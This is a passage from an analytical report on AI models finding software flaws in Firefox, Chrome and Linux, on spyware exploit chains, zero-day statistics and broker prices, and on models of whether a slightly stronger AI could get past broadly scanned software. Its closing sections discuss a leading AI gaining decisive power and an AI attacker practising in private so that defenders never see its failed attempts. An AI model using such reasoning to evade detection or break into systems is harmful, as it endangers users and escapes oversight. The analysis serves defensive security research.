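Mozilla also learned from attacks that failed. In JavaScript, objects inherit properties from shared templates called prototypes. Outside researchers had several times escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes that privileged code relied on. Before the AI searcher existed, Mozilla responded by freezing the prototypes by default instead of fixing each case. The logs of the AI search later showed many attempts to use the same route, and the frozen prototypes stopped them.

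### Google's Big Sleep and the search of Chrome

Project Zero and Google DeepMind developed Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding flaws. In 2024 it found a memory flaw in SQLite, a small database used in Chrome and Android, before the faulty code appeared in an official release.

In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers were preparing to use. Google's threat analysts had seen signs of a planned zero-day attack but could not identify the flaw, and Big Sleep used their clues to find it. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped such an attack. Because the clues narrowed the search, the case is better evidence for combining AI with the monitoring of attackers than for AI scanning alone.

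Researchers outside Google have also used AI to find flaws in Chrome. OpenAI reports that its researchers used Daybreak Red, its range of models for authorised security testing, to find two previously unknown flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine. Combined, the two flaws allowed an escape from V8's memory cage, which XBOW's chain also escaped. These finds show that AI could still find serious flaws in Chrome in 2026, but a few successes don't show how many are left or whether the number is falling.

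### Did later scans find fewer?

If repeated scanning uses up a program's flaws, later scans should find fewer. The cleanest test would be to run one model repeatedly with the same budget, fixing the flaws it finds each time. The published results for Firefox instead come from different models, teams and versions of the browser.

| Model | Result in Firefox | Earlier searches of the code |
|---|---|---|
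| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 22 flaws, 14 of high severity | Fuzzing and human review |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | 271 flaws, 180 of high severity | The same, plus Opus 4.6 |
| GPT-6 Cyber, autumn 2026 | 81 flaws of high severity | The same, plus several generations of AI models |

GPT-6 Cyber, the model behind the 948 Linux exploits, is a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained to find and exploit flaws. OpenAI released it to selected customers on 5 November. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, who says the model found the 81 flaws "even after further hardening with multiple generations of frontier models". GPT-6 Cyber also showed that 30 known Firefox problems were more serious than Mozilla had thought, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles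 et tester leur exploitation*.

This is direct evidence that a newer AI can find serious flaws after older ones have searched the same program. Independent verification of OpenAI's results is limited, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, but Mozilla rated the 81 flaws itself and has fixed many of them.

It is less clear whether the older models could have found these flaws. Nobody has reported giving Mythos Preview the same files and the same amount of time. Some of the flaws may be in code that Mozilla added after April. GPT-6 Cyber also comes from a different company than the Claude models, so it may have succeeded partly because it searches differently. Two equally capable models that search differently will each find flaws the other missed.

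The drop from 180 high-severity flaws to 81 could mean that fewer were left to find. But OpenAI's researchers may have searched less of Firefox, or searched less thoroughly, than Mozilla did in spring.

The totals for each release are also hard to interpret, because Mozilla began releasing new versions more often in September. Firefox went through three versions between April and 21 July, and six in the 14 weeks after that. Firefox 159 fixed 167 flaws in late October, which OpenAI's tools helped to find, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). Firefox 150 had fixed at least 316. If Firefox 159 covered about half as much time as Firefox 150, Mozilla was fixing flaws at about the same rate as in April.

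Counts in the public register are even less useful. Mozilla used to group many internally found memory flaws under one entry, so three entries covered the 316 flaws in Firefox 150. It now gives each flaw its own entry, which will raise the count even if nothing else changes. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn against judging a product's security by these counts alone. They also say that many recent releases contained more security fixes, which doesn't suggest that the supply of flaws was running out.

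People outside Mozilla were also still finding serious flaws. For Firefox 153, released three months after the big April update, Mozilla (2026) credits outside researchers with finding several high-severity flaws, including a sandbox escape.

OpenAI's searches of the Linux kernel, which Android also uses, show no sign that exploitable flaws are running out. GPT-5.5-Cyber produced 24 exploits that gave an ordinary user root access, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. In July GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 for $513,690, and in October GPT-6 Cyber produced 948 for $1.21 million (ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* gives both costs). The cost per exploit fell from about $3,100 to $1,279. But these figures count finished exploits, and a model that is better at exploiting flaws will produce more exploits even when there are fewer flaws to find.

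The number of flaws that other people had also found is more informative. OpenAI counts 588 of the 948 kernel flaws as previously unknown, so others already knew about the remaining 360. Help Net Security reports the same total: by the end of the ten-day project, maintainers had patched 61 of the flaws and people were publicly reporting and discussing another 299.

Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish live in a pond. They catch and mark 100 fish, release them, and later catch 80 more. If 40 of the 80 carry a mark, about half the fish in the pond are probably marked:

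total ≈ (first catch × second catch) / marked fish caught again = (100 × 80) / 40 = 200

Of the 948 flaws OpenAI found in the kernel, others had also found 360, or 38%. If OpenAI's finds were a random sample, everyone else had found about 38% of the exploitable flaws in the code it searched, and 62% were still unknown to the public. The true share was probably lower than 38%, because searchers tend to find the easiest flaws first, so their finds overlap more than they would by chance. The many people and AIs searching Linux in 2026 had apparently missed most of its exploitable flaws.

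A more hopeful sign came on 8 November, when Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true" (ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*). That would mean the backlog of known flaws was shrinking, but it would be weak evidence about the unknown ones.

### Can defenders now win?

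"The defects are finite," Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, and he thinks defenders will be able to find them all. He argues that attackers used to benefit from a gap between the flaws that machines could find and those that people could. An attacker could pay an expert to spend months looking for a single flaw that no fuzzer would reach, while Mozilla couldn't afford to search all of Firefox that way. If AI can find the same flaws cheaply, the attacker loses this advantage. Holley wrote that Mozilla had found no category or complexity of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't.

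He also wrote that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws the model found. He doubts that future models will discover kinds of flaws that humans can't understand, because programmers divide software like Firefox into parts that people can reason about. If he is right, a stronger AI would mostly find more flaws of familiar kinds, and faster.

The 81 later flaws are consistent with this, but they make it less likely that one thorough search is enough. A model that can find every kind of flaw may still miss many individual ones. In May, Mozilla was more cautious about its progress and acknowledged that it had not yet found all the old flaws in Firefox.

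Programmers also keep adding new flaws. Suppose that each month scanning removes a quarter of the remaining flaws and new code adds 20. The number of flaws then settles at 80, where scanning removes as many as new code adds. Removing half each month would lower that number to 40, but not to zero. Mozilla planned to scan changes as programmers submit them, which would reduce the number of new flaws that reach users. Holley sees a further risk in code written by AI. If it becomes too complicated for people to understand, flaws could multiply faster than defenders find them.

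Two thirds of Mozilla's 271 AI-found flaws were rated high severity, so they don't fit some sceptics' suspicion that many AI finds are duplicates or trivial, though many unsolicited reports do. A high rating doesn't prove that a flaw is exploitable, because Mozilla bases it largely on the type of memory error and generally doesn't try to build an exploit. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws it had reported, several hundred attempts costing about $4,000 produced working exploits for only two, and only in a test environment without Firefox's sandbox. Attackers could probably have used only a fraction of the 271 in a real chain. Mozilla fixes them anyway, because working out which ones are safe to ignore would take time and could go wrong.

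But fixing everything takes people. Jacobs reports that executives at large technology companies told Holley they expected to move thousands of engineers to this work for months. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that browsers and phones depend on, and many have neither access to the best models nor time to deal with the results. In June 2026 OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits began pairing AI searches with engineers who review the findings and help write patches (OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026)). Monthly vulnerability disclosures across all software rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures that ENTER.CO cites.

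Even Mozilla has had to limit the time it spends on bug reports, and it now requires a reproducible test case before it pays a bounty. After duplicate reports increased, it also gave its own automated tools seven days to find a new flaw before an outsider can claim a reward for it. Duplicates take up staff time, but they also suggest that many searchers are finding the same flaws, which helps defenders as long as they release fixes before attackers exploit those flaws.

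Mozilla can search and repair only its own part of the system, and Firefox also relies on operating systems and graphics drivers that other companies write. Some of that code gets little scrutiny, as with the Pixel's video driver. Even within Firefox, Mozilla's AI scans concentrate on files and functions chosen using human judgment and automated signals, so some parts get less attention. Shared libraries can also be a weak point. OpenAI's models have built exploits for a critical flaw in Brotli, the compression format whose decoder had avoided the mistake in WebP. As with WebP, every product that includes the faulty code needs the fix.

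## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In five of the seven cases, spyware vendors, state teams or criminals broke into people's devices. In the other two (Calif's attack on a Mac and the AI searches of Firefox), researchers found and reported the flaws, and nobody has described attacks that used them.

| Case | Target | Flaw | Why defenders missed it | Time in use | How it came to light | Main source of the edge |
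|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORCEDENTRY | iPhones, through iMessage | Overflow in an old image decoder, then logic flaws | Apple had left the decoder outside its new sandbox | About seven months in 2021 | The Citizen Lab searched the backup of an activist's phone | Overlooked component, plus skill in exploiting it |
| Operation Triangulation | iPhones, through iMessage | Font, kernel and Safari flaws, and undocumented hardware registers | No known software used the registers | Campaign from 2019 to 2023, age of each exploit unknown | Kaspersky noticed odd traffic on its own Wi-Fi | Information about the hardware |
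| BLASTPASS | iPhones, through iMessage | Overflow in the WebP decoder | Fuzzers ran the code, but never with the rare values needed | Start unknown, Apple's patch in September 2023 | The Citizen Lab checked a phone belonging to a civil society employee | Skill in reading code |
| Chrome and Android | Chrome on Windows and Android, Samsung phones | Flaws in V8, graphics libraries, drivers and an image decoder | Code around the browser got less scrutiny | Varied; the Samsung images span about seven months | Kaspersky, Google and Unit 42 captured samples | Overlooked components |
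| Coruna and DarkSword | iPhones without current updates | 23 exploits in one kit, six flaws in the other | Apple had fixed most of them, but many owners had not updated | Coruna since at least February 2025, DarkSword since November 2025 | Google and iVerify captured the kits | Slow updates |
| Calif's exploit | Mac with Memory Integrity Enforcement | Type confusion and a memory leak in file-sharing code | Unclear; at least four other parties also found one of the flaws | No known attacks | Calif reported it to Apple | Skill in exploiting flaws, plus a better tool |
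| AI searches of Firefox | Firefox | Hundreds of flaws, some 15 to 20 years old | Fuzzers could not reason about the code, and people could not read all of it | No known attacks | Anthropic, Mozilla and OpenAI searched with AI models | Better tool, in the defenders' hands |

The three iMessage attacks and the one on Samsung phones all began with a file that the phone passed to an image or font decoder. A simple rule would have blocked or limited each attack, even if no defender had found the flaw. Apple could have accepted fewer image formats in 2021 and insisted on real PNGs in 2023, and its kernel could have refused access to unlisted hardware addresses. Samsung could have sandboxed its decoder.

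The attackers needed something unusual at different stages. NSO needed it after finding the JBIG2 flaw, to turn the flaw into a working attack. In BLASTPASS, NSO needed it earlier, to notice the WebP flaw at all. The only unusual thing the criminals who used Coruna and DarkSword needed was a copy of the kit.

### What the yearly counts measure

Seven cases are too few to show a trend. The broadest public record is Google's yearly count of exploited zero-days. Charrier and colleagues put it at 90 for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Nearly half of the 90 were in business software and network equipment. Phone operating systems accounted for 15 and browsers for at most eight, together about a quarter of the total. The phone figure has varied proportionally more than the total, falling from 17 in 2023 to 9 in 2024 before rising to 15 in 2025.

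The latest rise doesn't necessarily mean that phones became easier to attack. Charrier and colleagues attribute it partly to longer chains. If each of five chains needs three flaws instead of two, the number of flaws counted rises from 10 to 15, even though attackers have no more ways in and must do more work. Longer chains affect the count for phones more than for other products. The Hacker News (2025) reports that about 90% of the chains with several zero-days in 2024 targeted mobile devices, while an attacker can often take over a firewall with a single flaw. The count can also understate what attackers achieve, as with the single flaw that gave them access to Samsung users' photos.

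Better detection raises the count too. Suppose attackers use 100 zero-days one year and defenders catch half. The next year attackers use 80, and defenders catch three quarters. The count rises from 50 to 60 even though attackers used fewer flaws. Something like this may have happened in 2025, when researchers recovered more complete chains. In earlier years they had sometimes found only one flaw from a chain.

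Google also keeps revising its totals as old attacks come to light. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) gave 97 for that year. The figure rose to 98 a year later and is now 100, while the 2024 figure has gone from 75 to 78. The total for 2021 is less settled. Stone's survey for Project Zero counted 58, her later review with Sadowski gave 106, and Charrier and colleagues now call 2023's total of 100 the record, which implies fewer than 100 for 2021. Google assigns each flaw to the year of its disclosure, so Triangulation's four zero-days count toward 2023 even if the attackers had used some of them for years. The phone count is small enough that one such campaign can account for much of the change in it.

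Google could say who had used 42 of the 90 zero-days. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026), surveillance vendors had definitely or probably used 18, state espionage groups 15 and criminals nine. The vendors' lead over the state groups would disappear if just three of the 48 unattributed zero-days were the work of states. Google is also well placed to catch the vendors, because it makes Android and Chrome, which they often attack. The vendors' dominance on phones is better established. In 2023 they accounted for 13 of the 17 known zero-days against Google's products and Android devices, according to The Record.

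### Attacks that nobody sees

All these figures leave out attacks that nobody caught, and Coruna gives some idea of how many there may be. Google could not match 11 of the exploits in Coruna to any registered flaw. If attackers used those as zero-days, the yearly counts have probably missed them.

Defenders often caught attackers because the attackers made mistakes or had bad luck. NSO's spyware left entries in a database that it had tried to clean. Triangulation's operators attacked a security company that was monitoring its own network, and criminals accidentally put the debug version of Coruna online. More careful attackers are less likely to become case studies and may also be more skilled, so the public record may understate how much skill matters.

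Publicity, by contrast, tends to make the typical attack seem more ingenious than it is. Analysts write long reports about exploits that impress them, such as NSO's computer made of drawing commands, while a dull flaw in a driver may get one line in a security bulletin. Stone's survey partly corrects for this because it covered every zero-day disclosed in 2021, and she found that most resembled flaws that were already public.

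Failed attempts are even harder to see than successful ones. A vendor that starts ten projects in a year and fails at nine looks the same from outside as a vendor that starts one and succeeds. The Citizen Lab has attributed at least one zero-click attack on iPhones to NSO, or suspected NSO of one, in every year from 2020 to 2023, but NSO's customers may still have had no working attack for months at a time. The crash logs from attempts made after Apple had patched the WebP flaw are among the few public traces of failure.

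A vendor can stay in business with one working chain, because it can use that chain against many targets and for several customers. The vendors' persistence therefore shows that Apple and Google have not closed every route, but it is weak evidence of how many routes are left or how many attempts it takes to find one. Survivorship bias also affects the evidence. Google was tracking about 40 vendors in 2024, but only a few, such as NSO, Intellexa and Paragon, appear in the best-documented attacks. Some of the others may have escaped notice, and some may have tried to break into current phones and failed.

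### What exploit prices show

Prices are another way to estimate how hard exploit chains are to build. Exploit brokers publish the most they will pay for a chain, and those offers should rise if better defences make the work harder. Reisinger (2016), in *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad*, reported that the broker Zerodium had tripled its payment for breaking into a fully updated iPhone to $1.5 million.

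The later Zerodium prices below come from Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* (2019) and Vice's *Exploit Sellers Say There are More iPhone Hacks on the Market*. The prices of Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, come from Security Affairs and from Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* (2026).

| Broker's list | iPhone, zero-click | iPhone, one-click | Android, zero-click |
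|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium, before January 2019 | $1.5 million | $1 million | not reported |
| Zerodium, January 2019 | $2 million | $1.5 million | not reported |
| Zerodium, September 2019 | $2 million | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| Crowdfense, 2019 | $3 million | not reported | $3 million |
| Crowdfense, 2024 programme | $5–7 million | $2.5–3.5 million | $5 million |

Crowdfense's offer for a zero-click iPhone chain rose by 11 to 18% a year between 2019 and 2024, well above general inflation. Stronger demand may explain part of the rise. 9to5Mac's *iOS and Android security is driving up the price* names Russia's war in Ukraine as a cause alongside better security.

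The prices of other targets help to separate the two causes. Trend Micro notes that Crowdfense pays much less for flaws in edge devices, which are the routers, firewalls and similar equipment that connect a company's network to the internet. Attackers clearly want such flaws, since just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to state groups in 2025 involved edge devices and security appliances. So the low price probably reflects how easy this equipment is to attack, though states may also develop these exploits themselves and need brokers less.

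Zerodium's price cut in September 2019 also suggests that supply matters. Its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, told Vice that the company was refusing some iPhone exploits because so many researchers had switched to attacking iPhones. As a buyer, he had an interest in describing exploits as plentiful. Andrea Zapparoli Manzoni, the director of Crowdfense, agreed that more iPhone chains were on the market but said many were not good enough for intelligence work.

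Bekrar said he would pay most for Android exploits until Apple improved Safari and iMessage. Apple rebuilt its handling of incoming messages a year later. Crowdfense offered the same price for Android and iPhone exploits in 2019, but its 2024 programme offered up to $2 million more for iPhone exploits. We would expect that gap if Apple's changes had made attacks harder, but a few published price lists aren't enough to prove that they did.

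Published prices are also advertisements. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offered up to $20 million for a phone exploit chain, but its offers started at $200,000, according to CPO Magazine. The broker claimed that its competitors' price lists were outdated and that they already paid more. Evidence of actual sales is scarce. Cyber Security News' *Zero-Days for Hacking WhatsApp Are Now Worth Millions of Dollars* cites leaked documents that put the price of a zero-click WhatsApp exploit for Android at $1.7 million in 2021.

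A high price doesn't mean a single attack takes years of expert work. Project Zero's Pixel 9 chain took about 18 weeks of work. Even if a researcher costs $500,000 a year, that work cost about $170,000, a small fraction of the $5 million that Crowdfense offers for Android. Crowdfense's customers want more than Project Zero built, including exploits that work on many phone models, which Zapparoli Manzoni considers almost impossible on Android. The price also has to cover failed searches, exclusive use and the risk that a patch soon makes the chain worthless.

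The prices fit the view that better defences have made phone attacks more expensive, but we can't tell from them by how much. Governments can still afford such attacks. A vendor can pay several million dollars for a chain and recover the money from more than one customer.

### Apple's warnings to targets

Apple sees some attempts that outside investigators never hear about. Since 2021 it has warned people it believes are targets of commercial spyware, and it says it has done so in more than 150 countries. It sent warnings to people in 110 countries in August 2026 (TechRepublic, *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware*, 2026) and to people in 99 countries at the end of October (Smalley, *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware*, 2026). One recipient, the journalist Ragıp Soylu, said the October warning was his third that year.

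A warning is evidence that someone tried to break into a phone. Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024) explains that only a forensic examination can show whether the attempt succeeded, and that these examinations have confirmed infections in many cases. In early November, it was still unclear whether the attempts behind the October round of warnings had succeeded. The researcher Costin Raiu, who had checked several of the warnings, told Smalley that he had so far seen no signs of compromise in the logs.

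In Germany, members of parliament, government staff and journalists received warnings. Hindustan Times' *Germany warns prominent public figures about possible iPhone hack* reports that the country's information security office did not know whether the warnings indicated infections or only attempts. The office advised recipients to assume that their phones might be compromised. That advice is sensible for a person at risk, but counting every warning as a successful attack would be a mistake.

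The warnings show that attackers were still targeting iPhones across much of the world a year after Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement. They could show much more if Apple published how many people it had warned, which iOS versions their phones ran and how many attempts had failed. These details can't be inferred from the number of countries, and Apple keeps its detection methods secret so that attackers can't adapt to them.

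It is also unclear whether targeting increased in 2026. In Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026), John Scott-Railton calls the scale and geographic spread of public posts about the August warnings "pretty unprecedented". But Apple had just begun to show its warnings on the iPhone's lock screen, so more recipients would have noticed and posted about them.

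Apple also says nobody has yet hacked a device running Lockdown Mode, according to ETV Bharat's *Apple Sends Spyware Alert To Users In 110 Countries* (2026). If that is true, Apple has protected its most threatened users better by switching off code than by finding the flaws in it. But outsiders can't verify the claim, and an attack on such a phone could have gone unnoticed like any other.

### How often skill decided the outcome

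All the attacks took some skill, since someone had to write each exploit. The more important question is how often the attackers got in only because they were better than the defenders at finding flaws.

Superior skill alone does not fully explain any of the five cases with known victims. BLASTPASS comes closest, because someone found a flaw that years of fuzzing had missed. But fuzzers can't read code, and the attack also depended on Apple's sandbox accepting a pass that it should have rejected.

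Overlooked components explain more of the attacks. They account for NSO's way into the iPhone in 2021, most of the routes out of Chrome's sandbox, and the attack on Samsung phones. In these cases, the attackers mainly had to examine code that the defenders had not checked carefully.

Slow updates probably account for the most victims, since Coruna alone compromised thousands of phones in 2025. Business equipment has the same weakness. In late 2025 Google captured a chain against SonicWall's remote-access appliances that combined two patched flaws with one zero-day. SonicWall had fixed one of the patched flaws without announcing the fix or registering the flaw, according to Charrier and colleagues, so customers had little reason to update quickly.

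Secret information was decisive only in Triangulation, and even there the attackers may have worked it out by experiment. Secret information could become more important, however. Charrier and colleagues describe a campaign in which China-linked spies stole technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code and internal development documents. Attackers could search stolen code for new flaws while outside researchers had only the finished product to test. The company would have the same code, so it could remove the attackers' advantage by searching thoroughly too.

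In FORCEDENTRY and Calif's attack on the Mac, skill mattered most after someone found the flaw, when experts turned what looked like just a crash into control of the device.

Intellexa's attacks on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, are the hardest to classify because nobody has published a full explanation of why Google's searches missed the five flaws they used. If finding those flaws took rare skill, then attackers relied on skill to get into Chrome and on overlooked drivers and libraries only to break out of its sandbox. If many researchers could have found the flaws and Intellexa bought the best exploits, its advantage was money and access to the market.

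## Would a slightly stronger AI outpace broad defensive scanning?

Some people argue that a slightly stronger AI might still find a way in after weaker AIs have scanned the world's important software and its makers have fixed what the scans found. Others argue that it might find almost nothing left to use.

### The two arguments

The argument for broad scanning goes like this:

1. Any given version of a program contains a finite number of exploitable flaws.
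2. The AIs just behind the leader are nearly as capable, so they can find almost any flaw that the leader can find.
3. Defenders will run many of these AIs on the software that matters, and its makers will fix the flaws.
4. The leader will therefore have few flaws left to use.

Mozilla's Bobby Holley, who said defects are finite, comes close to this view. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* extends similar thinking to biological and physical threats. It recommends a "Swiss cheese" defence of several imperfect layers whose holes rarely line up.

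The argument from elite spyware reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. Apple and Google search their products with large staffs, constant fuzzing and, more recently, AI.
2. Much smaller spyware companies have still broken into those products year after year.
3. They managed this because they were slightly better than the defenders at finding or exploiting flaws.
4. An AI slightly ahead of its competitors could therefore break into software that the competitors had scanned.

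This conclusion fits a wider belief, which *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) calls "AI monotheism", that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence can make their lead permanent, even over rivals who are only slightly behind. That belief depends on the AI rapidly improving itself, whereas the argument from spyware needs only a small, steady lead. Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations?* also warns that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power, but adds that software developers will have to rely on AI to find and patch flaws fast enough.

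There is little evidence that spyware companies were better than Apple or Google at finding flaws. If small attackers can keep succeeding without being more skilled, their success doesn't show that a small lead in skill decides the outcome. A calculation from 2001 explains how they can succeed without that lead.

### How a small attacker beats a huge tester

In *Security Economics*, Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, recalls that some people credit a talk he gave in December 2001 with founding the economics of security. His paper *Why Information Security is Hard* describes a hypothetical attacker and defender. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer. Brian, who works for the army, has to find the bugs Paddy would use before Paddy finds them.

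Anderson assumes that Windows 2000 contains a million bugs and that a tester needs a billion hours, on average, to come across any particular one. Paddy has a day job and tests for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours. To get each man's finds per year, multiply the number of bugs by his hours and divide by a billion:

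Paddy: 1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1

Brian: 1,000,000 × 10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 10,000

The 10,000 bugs Brian finds are only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that he doesn't know about Paddy's. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance of a match, but his own inputs give the smaller figures, which strengthen his case.) Paddy doesn't need to be a better tester than Brian to get in, because the program has so many bugs that two people searching it rarely find the same ones.

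Anderson considered several things that might help the defender. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy would need a hundred helpers or a grey market for trading finds, but that is still far less effort than Brian needs. Exploit brokers now run such a market. A single fix might also remove a large class of bugs. Anderson's example is a compiler that stops a common kind of overflow, and Apple's memory tagging has a similar aim. Developers could also make the security-critical part of a system small enough to search completely, but Anderson doubted that they would, because applications would become harder to write.

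He did not consider a defender who could search hundreds of times more. Brian would need 5 billion hours of testing a year, 500 times what he has, to find each bug five times on average. No army could hire enough people for that, but a company might buy that much machine time if AI makes each search cheap enough.

### When more searching helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both search more. In their model, a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The defender patches everything it finds, so the attacker can use only the rest:

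usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

If a program has ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker can expect to have 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 usable flaws. If each side finds five, the number rises to 2.5. At eight each it falls back to 1.6, and at ten each it is zero. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A plain-language account in War on the Rocks calls this "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

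Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla's earlier argument that defenders gain little from finding flaws because attackers seldom have the same ones. Their model supports this when both sides find only a small share of the flaws, but not once defenders find most of them. They conclude that better automated search could plausibly favour attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run, provided that defenders find flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

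Their model assumes that the last flaw takes no more effort to find than the first. In practice, searchers keep finding the same flaws again, so the last few take the most work. A simple alternative allows for this. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its inputs. Let d be the number of times that defenders can expect to find any given flaw, and a the same number for the attacker. If all finds are random and independent, then:

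share of flaws that defenders miss = e^(−d)

share that defenders miss and the attacker finds = e^(−d) × (1 − e^(−a))

Here e is about 2.718. If defenders find each flaw once on average, they will find some flaws several times and miss 37% entirely. All shares in the table are percentages of the original flaws.

| Defenders' expected finds per flaw | Defenders miss | An equally fast attacker can use | An attacker twice as fast can use |
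|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 25% | 37% |
| 1 | 37% | 23% | 32% |
| 2 | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

If defenders find each flaw once on average, an equally fast attacker ends up with 23% of all the flaws. An attacker half as fast still gets 14%, and one that is 10% faster gets 25%. An attacker can therefore persist without any capability advantage, and a small advantage adds little.

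An attacker that starts out as fast as the defenders and doubles its speed multiplies its usable flaws by 1 + e^(−d), which is 1 plus the share of flaws that defenders missed. Extra speed therefore helps most when defenders have hardly searched. It helps very little when defenders have searched enough to find each flaw five times on average, because so few flaws are left, though a program that started with 1,000 would still have about seven.

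OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel gives a rough idea of where real software stands. The overlap between its finds and everyone else's suggested that the others had missed 62% of the exploitable flaws. If so, their searches amounted to about 0.5 expected finds per flaw, close to the 0.7 at which an equally fast attacker gets the most. The estimate is crude, and every round of fixes should raise the number, but it suggests that Linux in October 2026 was still in the range where more searching by both sides could help attackers.

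### Blind spots

In the model, every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half the flaws are easy, and that defenders expect to find each easy flaw nine times and each hard flaw only once. The average is still five, but defenders miss 18% of all flaws instead of 0.7%, and nearly all the missed flaws are hard. A defender that reports a huge number of scans may therefore have done little to stop an attacker who looks for hard flaws.

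Scanners may also share blind spots. If a scanner finds each flaw once on average, it misses about 37% of them by chance. Ten such scanners working independently would together miss about 0.005%. If all ten run the same model in the same way and find exactly the same flaws, they would still miss 37%. Real scanners fall somewhere in between. The fuzzers that missed the WebP flaw shared a blind spot.

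In the extreme case, defenders' models cannot find some flaws at all. Suppose this is true of 20 of a program's 1,000 flaws, and that defenders can expect to find each of the others five times. An equally fast attacker using the same kind of model would get about seven usable flaws, while a leader whose model can find every flaw would get about 26. If defenders doubled their scanning, the attacker with the same kind of model would have almost nothing left, but the leader would still have those 20.

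An AI can lead by finding the same flaws sooner than others or by finding flaws that the others can't find at all. Broad scanning makes extra speed almost useless, but it has no effect on flaws that the scanners can't find. The argument from spyware would be much stronger if even slightly better AIs could find many flaws that the others couldn't.

There is little evidence of flaws that only a stronger model can find. Nobody has shown that earlier models couldn't have found the 81 Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber reported. Researchers could test this by giving one of those models the same files many more times. If it eventually found most of the 81, the newer model was mainly faster. If it kept missing them, the newer model can find flaws that the earlier one can't.

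Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that if attackers' and defenders' tools tend to find the same flaws, attackers have fewer flaws that defenders haven't found. A criminal who downloads the model that a software maker used for scanning will miss most of the flaws the software maker missed, but a leading AI that another company trained differently may find more of them. Defenders can reduce this risk by combining AIs from several companies with fuzzers and human reviewers.

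### Attacks that need several flaws

An attacker who needs a chain has to find a usable flaw at every stage. Suppose the chain has three stages and an average of m usable flaws remains at each. If the flaws are scattered at random, the chance that at least one full chain exists is:

(1 − e^(−m))³

With an average of two usable flaws per stage, the attacker has a 65% chance of being able to complete the chain. If scanning cuts the average to 0.2, the chance falls to 0.6%. For an attack that needs only one flaw, the same tenfold cut lowers the chance from 86% to only 18%. Sandboxes and separate kernels therefore make scanning much more effective, because the attacker needs a usable flaw at every stage.

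Chains also magnify a lead, but a small lead still gives only a small advantage. If the leader can use 10% more flaws at each stage, its chance of having a full chain rises from 0.6% to about 0.8%. If it can use twice as many, the chance rises to 3.6%. An attacker who would accept any of 100 unrelated products, each with a 0.6% chance of containing a full chain, has a 45% chance that at least one does.

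Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, worked out how layered defences hold up against enormous numbers of AI attacks. If each of n defences fails with probability p, an attempt gets through all of them with probability pⁿ. The number of independent attempts N that defenders can withstand, for an accepted risk L of at least one success, is then roughly:

N ≈ L / pⁿ

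Lohn's example uses weak defences that fail 43% of the time and an accepted risk of one in a thousand. Ten of these defences can withstand only about five attempts. By the same formula, 20 could withstand about 21,000 attempts, and 25 could withstand more than a million. Each extra layer multiplies the number of attempts the attacker needs.

That result depends on the defences failing independently, and on phones they often don't. On the Pixel 9, for example, one driver flaw replaced two stages. The result also assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures. Lohn considers attackers who do learn and, once they break a defence, can get past it in every later attempt. They fail about n(1 − p)/p times before they succeed, which is 13 times for ten of his weak defences and 27 for 20. The number of failures grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

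In that case, Lohn's argument relies on defenders noticing the failures. He calculates that 15 defences could hold off 100,000 attackers who learn, with less than a 5% risk of a breach, if each defence takes 20 attempts to break and defenders detect 5% of the attempts. But someone building a phone exploit can buy the phone and practise on it where Apple and Google can't see the failed attempts. An AI attacking widely sold software would have the same advantage. The advantage would be smaller against a company's internal network, which the AI can't copy and test in private.

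### Finding a flaw before someone uses it

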